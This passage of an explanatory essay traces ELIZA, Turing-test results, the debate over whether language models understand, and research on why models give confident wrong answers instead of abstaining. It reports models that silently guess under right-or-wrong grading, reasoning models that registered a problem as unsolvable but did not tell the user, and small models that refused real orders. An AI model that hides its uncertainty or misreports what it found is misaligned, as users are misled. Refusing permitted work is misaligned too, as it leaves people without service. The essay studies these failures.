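The user only has to pick the relevant figure, without checking a paraphrase or answering a question. But the number of answers can grow quickly, since a question with three independent ambiguities, each with two readings, has eight interpretations. The program can show only the readings it finds, so this method would not have helped with Indiana unless the program had also recognised "in" as a preposition. The method also suits questions much better than commands, because sending a confidential draft to both Sams would disclose it to the wrong one before the user could choose.

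## Why did users believe that ELIZA understood them?

ELIZA could reply to anything because it never had to work out what a sentence meant. It looked for a keyword and turned part of the user's sentence into a reply. If it found no keyword, it printed a remark that would fit almost anywhere. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, who wrote the program, kept the keywords and replies in a separate file called a script. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum's paper *ELIZA* (1966) describes the program in enough detail for a reader to work through it by hand.

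### How ELIZA produced a reply

Each time the user typed something, the program went through these steps:

1. It read the words from left to right and looked each one up in its list of keywords, which had about 50 entries in the largest script Weizenbaum had tried. As it read, it swapped "my" for "your", "I" for "you" and "you" for "I".
2. It kept only one phrase. Once it had found a keyword, it dropped everything after the next comma or full stop.
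3. If the phrase contained several keywords, it used the one with the highest *rank*. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" are keywords. Weizenbaum gave "everybody" the higher rank, because people who say "everybody" usually have someone specific in mind, and the program could then ask who.
4. It compared the phrase with that keyword's *decomposition patterns*, in order, until one matched. A 0 in a pattern stands for any number of words.
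5. It filled in a *reassembly template*, in which a number stands for one part of the matched phrase. Each pattern had several templates, and the program used them in rotation to avoid repeating itself.

Weizenbaum gives the example "You are very helpful", which the swap turns into "I are very helpful". The keyword is the original "you", whose first pattern, `(0 I remind you of 0)`, doesn't match. The second, `(0 I are 0)`, matches and divides the phrase into four parts: nothing, "I", "are" and "very helpful". ELIZA puts the fourth part into the first template, `(What makes you think I am 4)`, and prints "What makes you think I am very helpful".

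The reply is grammatical and relevant, but the program copied only two of the user's words, "very helpful." It had no dictionary of meanings, so it would have replied just as smoothly to "You are very glorp."

The sentence "The funeral is on Tuesday" contains none of DOCTOR's keywords. The toy grammar for moon rocks would reject it, but when a user types it to ELIZA, the program gives the next of four stock replies.

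When ELIZA found no interpretation of what the user had typed, which is a non-understanding, it printed one of four replies. One was "I am not sure I understand you fully", which was true but understated. From a database interface this reply would count as a loud failure, but from a therapist it sounds like an invitation to say more. The other three were a prompt to continue, a question about what her remark brought to mind, and a question about whether the subject stirred strong feelings in her. None of these three revealed the failure. With any of the four replies, the user saw an ordinary turn in the conversation. The script also contained the reply "I understand", which came up in rotation after the user had typed "yes" a few times.

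ELIZA had a more impressive way to cover for a missing keyword. When "my" was the highest-ranking keyword in a phrase, the program also stored a transformed copy for later. Early in Weizenbaum's published conversation, the user types that her boyfriend made her come there. Much later she types only "Bullies", which is not a keyword. ELIZA responds with a question about whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come there. The program had printed the oldest remark in its store after a fixed opening chosen at random, but a reader might well see the question as an insight into her relationships.

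The published conversation appears to be a fair record of what the program could do. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how researchers recovered ELIZA's original code, ran it with a corrected copy of the 1966 script, and reproduced the conversation in all but two places.

### Why the therapist's role hid the gap

DOCTOR imitated a therapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients to talk by reflecting their statements back to them. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a therapist is one of the few people who can plausibly seem to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has some purpose, not that the therapist has never heard of boats.

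Weizenbaum stressed that the speaker makes this assumption herself. She credits her partner with background knowledge and reasoning, and uses them to explain the replies. He thought that an odd reply could even improve her opinion of her partner, since she might find a deeper explanation. But he also thought she could abandon her view of the partner entirely if her explanations became too strained.

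The same program could not have answered questions about moon rocks. The toy grammar accepts "What rock contains magnesium", but DOCTOR's first template for the keyword "what" is "Why do you ask". A geologist would see at once that the program had failed, because she wanted the name of a rock. Someone talking about her mother isn't looking for a specific answer, so she has nothing to check the reply against.

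*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) doubts that Weizenbaum set out to build a conversation partner. He later told the historian Pamela McCorduck that the therapist was a simple way to create an "illusion of mutual understanding", but *ELIZA Reinterpreted* treats this as an after-the-fact account. It cites the title of Weizenbaum's paper on ELIZA, which presents the program as a tool for studying communication between people and machines. Weizenbaum's paper does propose such studies, including experiments on how a script could keep people convinced that a human was typing.

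### What Weizenbaum concluded

Weizenbaum reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, but he gave no numbers and did not describe how he had tested them. He thought the program showed how easily a machine could create an illusion of understanding, and perhaps of credible judgment. He wrote that "a certain danger lurks there" because people were increasingly making important decisions in response to computer output.

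Weizenbaum wrote that one of ELIZA's main objectives so far had been "the concealment of its lack of understanding". To get corrections from users, a program would instead have to reveal its misunderstandings, and he considered this change a precondition for any effective natural-language system modeled on ELIZA. He also proposed a stricter test of understanding, based on whether the listener could draw valid conclusions from what someone had said. For example, if a user said that he was not married and later mentioned his wife, an improved ELIZA should infer that he was probably widowed or divorced.

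In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum argued that computers should never make important decisions because they would always lack human qualities such as compassion and wisdom. He came to this view partly because people readily saw human qualities in ELIZA.

The stories people retell about ELIZA are often about privacy. In one, Weizenbaum's secretary was outraged to learn that he could read the records of her conversations with the program. Her outrage is not strong evidence that she believed ELIZA understood her, since people also want privacy for their diaries without believing that a diary understands them.

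Later writers coined the phrase "ELIZA effect", which does not appear in Weizenbaum's 1966 paper. The sociologist Sherry Turkle described the effect as a general tendency to treat responsive programs as more intelligent than they are. Her definition therefore excludes cases where a program has the intelligence that the user sees in it.

### ELIZA in modern Turing tests

Controlled evidence came more than fifty years later from Turing tests, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner, called a witness, and decides whether it is a person or a machine. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists then at UC San Diego, tested ELIZA alongside language models several times.

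In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), volunteers on a public website judged whether they were chatting with a person or a machine, and many played more than once. ELIZA passed as human in 22% of its 171 games, better than any version of GPT-3.5 and several versions of GPT-4. Jones and Bergen suggest that ELIZA benefited from lacking the usual signs of a language model, such as long and helpful answers. Its replies also contained few claims that could be wrong. Some judges said they decided ELIZA was a person because it seemed too bad to be a current AI model.

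The next experiment was better controlled. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) recruited 500 paid participants through Prolific and randomly assigned them to conditions. Each participant played one five-minute game. ELIZA again scored 22%.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) used Turing's original, harder design, in which a judge talks to a person and a program at the same time and must choose which is the person. They recruited 284 students and Prolific workers and analysed 1,023 games. In *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, Dolan (2026) reports the results of a replication that gave judges 15 minutes.

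| Experiment | ELIZA | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, one witness, up to 5 minutes | 22% | GPT-4: 6% to 50%, depending on its instructions | 66% |
| 2024, one witness, 5 minutes | 22% | GPT-3.5: 50%; GPT-4: 54% | 67% |
| 2026, person and program together, 5 minutes | 23% | GPT-4.5 playing a character: 73% | 27% against GPT-4.5 |
| 2026, person and program together, 15 minutes | 17% | GPT-5 playing a character: 59% | 41% against GPT-5 |

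The percentages in the first two rows are the share of games in which the judge thought the witness was human. In the last two rows, a program scored only when the judge mistook the real person for the machine, so 23% there is arguably a stronger result than 22% in the earlier tests.

Most judges therefore saw through ELIZA, usually citing its unnatural replies and its unawareness of context. The setting was also much less favourable than Weizenbaum's, because he had told people to talk to ELIZA as they would to a psychiatrist, whereas these judges were looking for a machine. They also asked the questions, which took away ELIZA's main advantage. In the 2026 tests, judges were especially accurate when they gave reasons such as a witness always answering with another question, which DOCTOR does constantly.

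Jones and Bergen included ELIZA partly to measure the ELIZA effect, but the rate at which judges took it for a human, 22%, is a poor estimate of how many people would think it understood them. A user can know that a program is a machine and still feel that it understands. Conversely, some judges thought ELIZA was too bad to be an AI and took it for a human who was not following the conversation very well.

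### Does humanlike wording make a program seem more competent?

The 2026 experiment shows how much presentation affects whether a program seems human. Jones and Bergen gave the same models either brief instructions to pass as human or a detailed *persona* of an introverted young person who used slang and knew about internet culture. GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games with the brief instructions and 73% with the persona. LLaMa-3.1-405B, a model from Meta, won 38% and 56%. Although GPT-4.5 was a far more capable program than ELIZA, it did not do significantly better with the brief instructions among either the students or the Prolific workers.

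Judges in the 2024 test relied mainly on how the other party communicated. Of their reasons, 43% concerned linguistic style and 24% concerned social or emotional qualities, while only 10% concerned knowledge or reasoning. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

This evidence doesn't show that a humanlike style also makes users think a program is more competent. The judges were never asked how well a witness had understood them, and some of the features that made a program seem human would make an assistant seem worse. In the 2023 test, models generally did better when their instructions called for more spelling mistakes. In 2026, some judges decided that a witness was human because it didn't know something that any AI should know. Users might easily recognise an assistant as a machine because its prose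 is polished and well informed, and trust it for the same reason.

### Can a program trained on text understand what it reads?

ELIZA clearly did not understand its users, but whether language models do is much more controversial. In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known argument that language models cannot understand, at least if they learn only from text. They define meaning as the relation between a linguistic form, such as a written sentence, and the speaker's intention in using it, which is usually about something outside language. They argue that a program that learns only from forms cannot learn meaning because it never observes these intentions.

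Bender and Koller imagine a very intelligent octopus that taps an underwater cable carrying messages between two people on separate islands. The octopus learns the statistical patterns in the signals and eventually takes the place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk well enough. Then the other islander meets a bear and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, or anything it could connect with those words. According to Guerzhoy's (2024) summary of the argument in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, more complicated questions would necessarily reveal how shallow the octopus's understanding was.

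Critics have attacked both the definition and the prediction. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) concedes that a text-only model could not recognise a real bear, but argues that it could in principle acquire a mastery of language similar to a person's. It also objects to treating "understanding", a vague word, as one thing that a system either has or lacks. *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems* (2023) accepts that representations learned from text have no connection to the world, but points out that developers can add one, for example by combining text with images.

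*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) goes further and argues that text already contains much of the missing information. A language model and an image model each represent concepts as points in a space. Even when the two models are trained separately, a linear transformation can closely align their spaces. This suggests that a model can learn from text alone that, for example, bears are more like wolves than like sticks, and that it arranges concepts roughly as a model trained on pictures does. This is a good answer to the claim that text reveals nothing about the world. It is less relevant to requests, because knowing what drafts and people are does not tell an assistant which Sam the user meant.

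For requests, the better evidence is what models get done, such as the many GPT-5 patches that passed the tests in Mehta's experiment. It is hard to see how a model could fix real bugs so often without recovering, in some practical sense, what the people who reported them wanted fixed. This does not strictly refute Bender and Koller, because developers train these models on examples and ratings of how to follow instructions as well as on bare text. But it does mean that a user who credits such a model with understanding a request will often be right. Weizenbaum (1967) took a similarly practical view in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*. He argued that neither people nor machines can achieve absolute understanding, and that whether a given level of understanding is adequate depends on the purpose of the conversation.

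Even so, ELIZA clearly shows that a program can produce a coherent, relevant reply without understanding the sentence it is replying to. A fluent reply is therefore weak evidence that a program understood that particular request, even if the program usually does understand.

Suppose a language model interprets 90 of every 100 requests correctly and answers the other 10 just as fluently. When a user receives a fluent answer, the chance that the model understood her request is 90%, the same as before she saw the answer. Now suppose a parser also interprets 90 correctly but rejects 8 of the other 10. It answers 92 requests and is right about 90 of them, or 98%, so an answer is evidence that the parser understood her request.

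ELIZA's replies consisted largely of the user's own words, so users had little to check for signs of a misunderstanding. The content of a language model's answer can make a misunderstanding easier to notice. For example, if an assistant reports that it has sent a draft to Sam Jones, a user who meant Sam Patel can catch the mistake by reading the name.

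## Why does a language model answer where a parser would stop?

A language model can compute a probability for every possible next word after any text, so it doesn't need a fallback like the stock remarks ELIZA used when a sentence contained none of its keywords.

The toy grammar for moon rocks makes the difference easy to count. Its nine words can form 6,561 strings of four words. The grammar gives a structure to 100 of these, and the parser reports a failure for the rest. A language model gives all 6,561 a probability, even "emits emits rock which". It multiplies the probabilities of the individual words, each given the words before it:

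P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

In practice the units are *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The network computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

A language model converts scores to probabilities by taking the exponential of each token's score and dividing by the total. Exponentials are always positive, so every token gets some probability. The division makes the probabilities add up to one, so none is left for "none of these". Only the differences between scores matter. With two candidates, scores of 2.0 and 1.6 give about 60% and 40%, and so do scores of -8.0 and -8.4. Low scores for every token therefore don't stop the model the way a failed parse stops a parser.

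### One request with two readings

Suppose someone tells a calendar assistant to "move Thursday's 2 pm meeting forward two hours". Some people would mean noon and others 4 pm. When the model generates the new start time, it might assign a probability of 60% to noon and 40% to 4 pm.

The program now has to pick one. If it always takes the most probable token, it writes noon every time. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, it writes noon in 60% of cases. If 60% of users mean noon, the first method is right 60% of the time and the second 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). With either method, the user sees a single time, and nothing in the reply shows that the other was also likely.

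The split also disappears once the model outputs a time. The model computes later words from text that includes that time, so a confirmation that the meeting now starts at noon might have a probability close to 100%.

A language model can also generate a clarifying question, but it usually has to start the question before it reaches the start time. If starting the calendar change has a probability of 85% and starting a question has 15%, a program that takes the most probable token will always start the change. PRECISE could return a question because it found every matching interpretation before it wrote a query. A model that writes out its reasoning first may also find both interpretations in time, but the softmax formula doesn't require it to.

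Producing one word at a time only partly explains why a language model answers where a parser would stop. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that people also produce one word at a time, and people can say "I don't know". Generating words this way guarantees some output, but training largely determines whether that output is an answer, a refusal or a question.

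### What training adds

Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Kalai and his co-authors show why this stage produces false statements even if the training text contains none. Their proof uses the model as a classifier, which labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a set probability. They find that the model's rate of false output is, roughly, at least twice the classifier's error rate. If no pattern distinguishes true statements from false ones, as with the birthdays of obscure people, the classifier makes many errors, so the model produces many false statements. In a simplified setting, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

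That result concerns facts, and the paper explicitly excludes misreadings. In its example, a user asks about phones, meaning land lines, and gets an answer about cellphones. Nothing in the prompt or the response shows that the answer is wrong, so it is not an error under the paper's definition.

Later training can make a model more decisive without giving it more information about the user. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that training on human preferences rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct, and that fine-tuning often shifts probability toward the answers that were already most likely. In the calendar example, doubling the difference between the two scores would change the probabilities from 60% and 40% to about 69% and 31%.

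### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues think models keep guessing after this later training mainly because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know" and a request for clarification, so any answer that might be right has a higher expected score than no answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this grading, and the tenth gave only partial credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers use the scores to choose data, methods and models, so a habit of guessing can survive even if nobody wants it.

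This argument also applies to misreadings, because it requires only that the model be uncertain which answer the grader will accept, and that uncertainty can be about what the question means. In the calendar example, writing noon has an expected score of 0.6, and asking scores 0.

Their remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is correct and *L* the penalty for an error, with one point for a correct answer and zero for abstaining. The expected score for answering is

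*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

The expected score from answering is above zero when *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, or *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). To make a model answer only when *p* is above a threshold *t*, the grader sets *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). Then 1 + *L* = 1/(1 − *t*), so *L*/(1 + *L*) = *t*, and the expected score is above zero only when *p* > *t*.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty *L* | Expected score for writing "noon" at 60% |
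|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

Under the same rule, if a silent error is *c* times as bad as a refusal, then *c* = 1 + *L* and the threshold is 1 − 1/*c*. RoomLine's measured ratio of 2.24 gives a threshold of about 55%, so a system like it should go ahead when it is 60% sure. The ratio of 5.4, at which the invented systems A and B were equally good, gives about 81%.

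Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how grading changes the apparent value of a simple safeguard. Four leading models each answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained when they judged their two answers inconsistent. The safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, but it also lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28, yet a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard.

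When the question stated the scoring rule, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they still guessed too much. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

### What critics accept and dispute

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) accept that incentives shape a model's visible behaviour and may reduce how often it guesses, but they deny that incentives are the underlying cause. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, must always generate a continuation, so in their view it can only guess. They also argue that its probabilities reflect patterns in text and not knowledge, so it has no basis for deciding when to abstain.

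Their first argument seems weak, because "I don't know" is also a continuation. They accept that a model can learn to produce it as one more pattern, and that may be enough for a user. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* bases its claim that hallucinations are not inevitable on the same ability to abstain.

The second argument raises a real difficulty. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a scoring rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that it can estimate its chance of being right. There is some evidence that models' probabilities are informative. Kalai and his co-authors reproduce a chart in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, though less closely after reinforcement learning. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports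 that moderate rewards for abstaining during training significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, which would be hard to explain if models had no information about their chance of being right.

Ackermann and Emanuilov would instead add an outside module that checks claims against a structured store of facts and makes the system abstain when a claim fails the check. This might work well for birthdays, but no store of facts records whether this user meant noon.

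Other researchers mostly doubt that anyone has isolated the effect of grading. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that Kalai and colleagues name both inability and incentives as causes but do not separate them empirically. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) treats "rewards favor answering" as a hypothesis and proposes testing it by comparing models trained under randomly assigned reward schemes.

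Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) and found that they barely respond to stated stakes. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. The models responded to the explicit option to abstain and largely ignored the penalty for a mistake. This suggests that a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model is weighing its chances of being right. It doesn't refute the account of how models learn to guess, since reading about a penalty is different from training under one.

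### Valid output with the wrong meaning

Programs that use a language model often need its output in a fixed format, such as an SQL query or JSON, a common format for passing data between programs. *Constrained decoding* guarantees the format by putting a parser back into the system. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes the basic method, which repeats these steps for every token:

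1. The model computes its probabilities for the next token.
2. A checking program identifies the tokens that cannot continue a valid output and sets their probabilities to zero.
3. It rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and the system picks a token from those.

LUNAR's parser checked the user's question, but this one checks the model's output, so it can't reject a request. It can only make the model write a different reply.

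This works extremely well for syntax. PICARD, an early version for SQL, almost eliminated invalid queries, according to *Semantic Parsing for Complex Data Retrieval* (2023). PICARD also used the layout of the database to block some meaningless queries, such as those for a column that a table does not have. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) reports that a newer method produced 100% valid syntax in every configuration tested, but the accuracy of the SQL results still depended heavily on how the program searched for an output. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that such constraints control "form but not content".

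In the calendar example, `{"start": "12:00"}` and `{"start": "16:00"}` are both valid JSON. The parser allows both, so the probabilities remain 60% and 40%. Stricter rules don't help much. *AGDecode* (2026) adds rules about context and meaning to those about syntax, but a general rule can exclude only times that are wrong for everyone, such as 3 am.

Constrained decoding can turn a loud failure into a silent one. Suppose the model gives a 50% probability to starting a clarifying question and 50% to the opening bracket of the JSON. A question is not valid JSON, so the parser removes it, and the bracket's probability becomes 100%. The model then has to choose a time. Designers can avoid this by including a refusal or a question among the valid outputs.

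### The pizza-ordering experiment

Ahmed and colleagues included such a refusal in their experiment. They trained two small models to turn pizza and drink orders into structured data, using PIZZA, a public dataset with about 2.5 million training orders generated from a grammar and 1,357 test orders written by people. The dataset has no category for text that is not an order, and they report that a model trained on it alone turns "hehe hehe" into a pizza order.

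Their main question was whether the output format affects silent errors. They wrote the same structure in six ways. For "i want a pie with pepperoni and extra cheese", the plain-word format is `pizza 1 extra cheese pepperoni` and the symbolic one is `p 1 +cheese pepperoni`. The dataset's native format uses nested brackets and labels, and needs about four times as many tokens as plain words on the larger model. They trained each model in each format with five sizes of training pool and five random seeds, which makes 300 runs. These are the results with the largest pool, as percentages of the test orders:

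| Format | Correct | Silently wrong | Unparseable | Refused | Silently wrong, smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native brackets | 85.8 | 10.3 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 17.9 |
| JSON | 81.6 | 14.9 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 19.1 |
| Shortened brackets | 75.2 | 17.4 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 16.9 |
| Tagged values | 85.9 | 11.6 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 21.4 |
| Symbols | 79.7 | 8.3 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 13.1 |
| Plain words | 87.5 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 10.0 |

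The first four columns of figures are for Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 0.8 billion parameters, and the last is for LFM2.5-350M, which has 0.35 billion.

On the larger model, plain words and native brackets were about equally accurate, and the difference was not statistically reliable. But plain words produced fewer than half as many silent errors, 4.5% against 10.3%. That gap appeared on both models with every size of training pool. Much of it came from negation. With native brackets, the larger model silently got a negation wrong in 2.0% of orders, compared with 0.2% for plain words, where the output includes "no onions" much as the customer said it. Shorter output did not help by itself, since shortening the bracket labels to single letters lowered accuracy by 10.6 points.

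Output in the plain-word format also failed to parse more often. Constrained decoding would remove those failures by forcing the model to write a valid order. Some of the forced orders might be right, but if all were wrong, silent errors would rise from 4.5% to 9.1%, close to the rate for native brackets. The experiment did not test constrained decoding, but this possible rise in silent errors is a reason a designer might prefer to keep some unparseable output.

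These figures may not hold for large assistants. Both models have under a billion parameters, and Ahmed and his co-authors warn that the effect may shrink in larger models. The task is also narrow. Most pizza orders have one sensible reading, so many of the silent errors are probably mistakes in writing down a clear order rather than choices between two plausible meanings.

To teach the models to refuse, Ahmed and his co-authors made 30% of the training examples chatter, gibberish, off-menu requests and other text that was not purely an order. In a separate test, the models rejected 95.9% to 99.0% of such inputs, even though these used words the models had not seen in training. But the larger model also refused 2.1% to 5.4% of real orders, and the smaller one refused 6.3% to 10.1%.

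Almost every real order the models refused contained a word that was not in the training grammar. Many included greetings, thanks or an explanation of why the customer needed five pizzas. With plain words, the larger model refused 6.1% of orders that contained a greeting, "please" or "thanks", and 2.6% of the others. Users of Masque would have recognised the problem, since the system could have filled the order but rejected it because of its phrasing. Ahmed and his co-authors suggest that a softer rule, or refusal examples in more natural language, could reduce these refusals.

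## Have wrong answers replaced refusals as models improved?

If grading rewards guessing, newer models should decline less often than older ones and give wrong answers to some requests that older models declined. Several groups have measured whether this happened, and their results vary with the period, the developer and how they count failures.

The silent error rate, *S*, is the share of all requests that fail silently. It is easily confused with the share of *failures* that are silent, which is *S*/(1 − *A*), where *A* is accuracy. Suppose an old model gets 50 of every 100 requests right, gets 20 wrong and declines 30, while its successor gets 90 right, gets 9 wrong and declines 1. Silent errors have fallen from 20% of requests to 9%, but risen from 40% of failures to 90%. Users of the new model get fewer wrong answers, but they rarely get a warning when it fails.

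### Thirty-two models from 2020 to 2023

The best-known evidence that wrong answers replaced refusals comes from *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), which tested ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from the BigScience project. Some were "raw" models, trained only to predict text. The others had also been trained to follow instructions, many of them using human feedback.

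The models did five kinds of task:

- adding two numbers of up to 100 digits
- unscrambling anagrams of 3 to 20 letters
- naming the largest city within a given distance of another city
- answering multiple-choice science questions, from basic to graduate level
- transforming information, for example by shortening the keynote talks in a conference agenda

Zhou and colleagues asked every question in 15 wordings and sorted the roughly 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and *avoidant*. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions were correct more often. But avoidance fell drastically between the smallest GPT-3 model and text-davinci-003, a later version trained with human feedback, and incorrect answers took its place. Avoidance rose slightly with GPT-3.5-turbo, then almost disappeared with GPT-4. The LLaMA models changed in the same direction, but less.

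To separate the effects of size and training, they compared raw LLaMA and BLOOM models with further-trained versions of the same models. The further-trained versions avoided far fewer questions and gave far more incorrect answers. Among the raw models, larger ones also gave more incorrect answers. So both measures got worse in this experiment, even though accuracy improved.

However, "avoidant" covers more than refusals. It includes any output that can't be read as an answer, such as an irrelevant continuation of the question, and raw models produced many such outputs. The early models therefore often failed loudly without admitting ignorance, so later models did not lose a skill by doing this less. When the further-trained models avoided a question, they were more likely to explain that they didn't know the answer, which Zhou and colleagues consider an improvement.

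These models mostly did not avoid hard questions more than easy ones, as they would have if their avoidance reflected the limits of their ability. They also made mistakes on very easy questions, so users could not rely on them at any level of difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether people could catch the errors. They showed models' outputs to participants recruited through Prolific and asked them to mark each one as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. The dangerous mistake is to mark an incorrect answer as correct. Participants rarely did this with easy additions and with a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check. In nearly all other cases, they did it too often for Zhou and colleagues to consider the models safe to use under human supervision. Participants could accept a wrong answer even when they recognised that the question was hard.

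Most of the participants were not experts, and someone who doesn't know the towns around Altea is unlikely to notice that a model has named the wrong one. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary users can't compensate for a model's errors on subjects they don't know. It is much weaker evidence about misread requests, because users know what they meant.

All the models in the study date from 2023 or earlier. None used tools or reasoned at length before answering, and Zhou and colleagues warn that models that do might behave differently. They also gave the models no standing instructions, so no model was told to decline when it was unsure.

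### The effect of reasoning training

Developers have since trained many models to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that this made models worse at noticing when they cannot answer a question. It tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. In one example, a dog's owner has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. A response counted as an abstention if it refused outright, expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing.

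Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. This happened even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of those questions unanswerable by deleting the information before the final question. The reasoning models often invented the missing information, and gave a definite answer even after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. Allowing more reasoning raised accuracy on reasoning tasks but generally made abstention worse. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models registered internally that a problem was unsolvable but did not tell the user.

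Other results from AbstentionBench are harder to reconcile with the *Nature* study. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well. Kirichenko and colleagues also followed one model through its later training, which improved both accuracy and abstention overall. Only the last stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct, made abstention worse. That suggests that particular kinds of reward cause the problem, rather than training models to be helpful in general.

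The finding about reasoning comes mainly from two models, and the best-known systems in the test, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old. A carefully written system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request) made models abstain more often, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it gave them the ability to reason about uncertainty.

### NewsGuard's audits of news questions

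NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims spreading online and records whether they repeat the claim, debunk it or give no answer. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of responses in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same period, non-responses fell from 31% to zero.

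False claims replaced only some of the non-responses. Of the 31 percentage points that non-responses lost, 17 went to false claims and 14 to debunks, which rose from 51% to 65% of responses. NewsGuard (2025) announced that the average "fail rate" had doubled, but its monthly reports count non-responses as failures, and by that definition the rate fell from 49% to 35%.

The choice of month also matters a great deal:

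| Month | Repeated a false claim | No response | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The June row comes from NewsGuard (2025) and the July row from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). If the anniversary report had appeared a month earlier, it would have shown false claims rising only from 18% to 20%. The jump between July and August probably reflects the claims tested rather than a sharp decline in the chatbots, because the auditors test newly circulating claims each month and some are harder to debunk than others. The samples are also small. The June audit had 330 responses from 11 chatbots, or 30 each. AdNews' *AI false information rate nearly doubles* (2025) gives August 2025 results ranging from 10% for Claude to 56.67% for Pi, which would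 be 3 and 17 responses out of 30.

Non-responses fell more steadily than false claims rose, and NewsGuard plausibly attributes the fall to web search. Chatbots used to decline questions about recent events because their training data ended too early. Web search let them answer, but they sometimes treated unreliable sites as credible. If this explanation is right, these refusals disappeared mainly because developers added a tool, not because models became more willing to guess.

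### Models in 2026

The best recent figures come from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's test of 6,000 difficult factual questions in subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Models get no tools. They are told to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. The main score, or index, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers divided by all the questions the model did not get right, and so is very nearly the share of failures that are silent.

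Any two of these figures are enough to calculate the others. For Claude 4.1 Opus, accuracy was 36% and the index was 4.8, so about 31% of its answers were wrong. The rows below are calculated from published figures in the same way.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or only partly right | Wrong, as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
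| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 39% | 5% | 88% |
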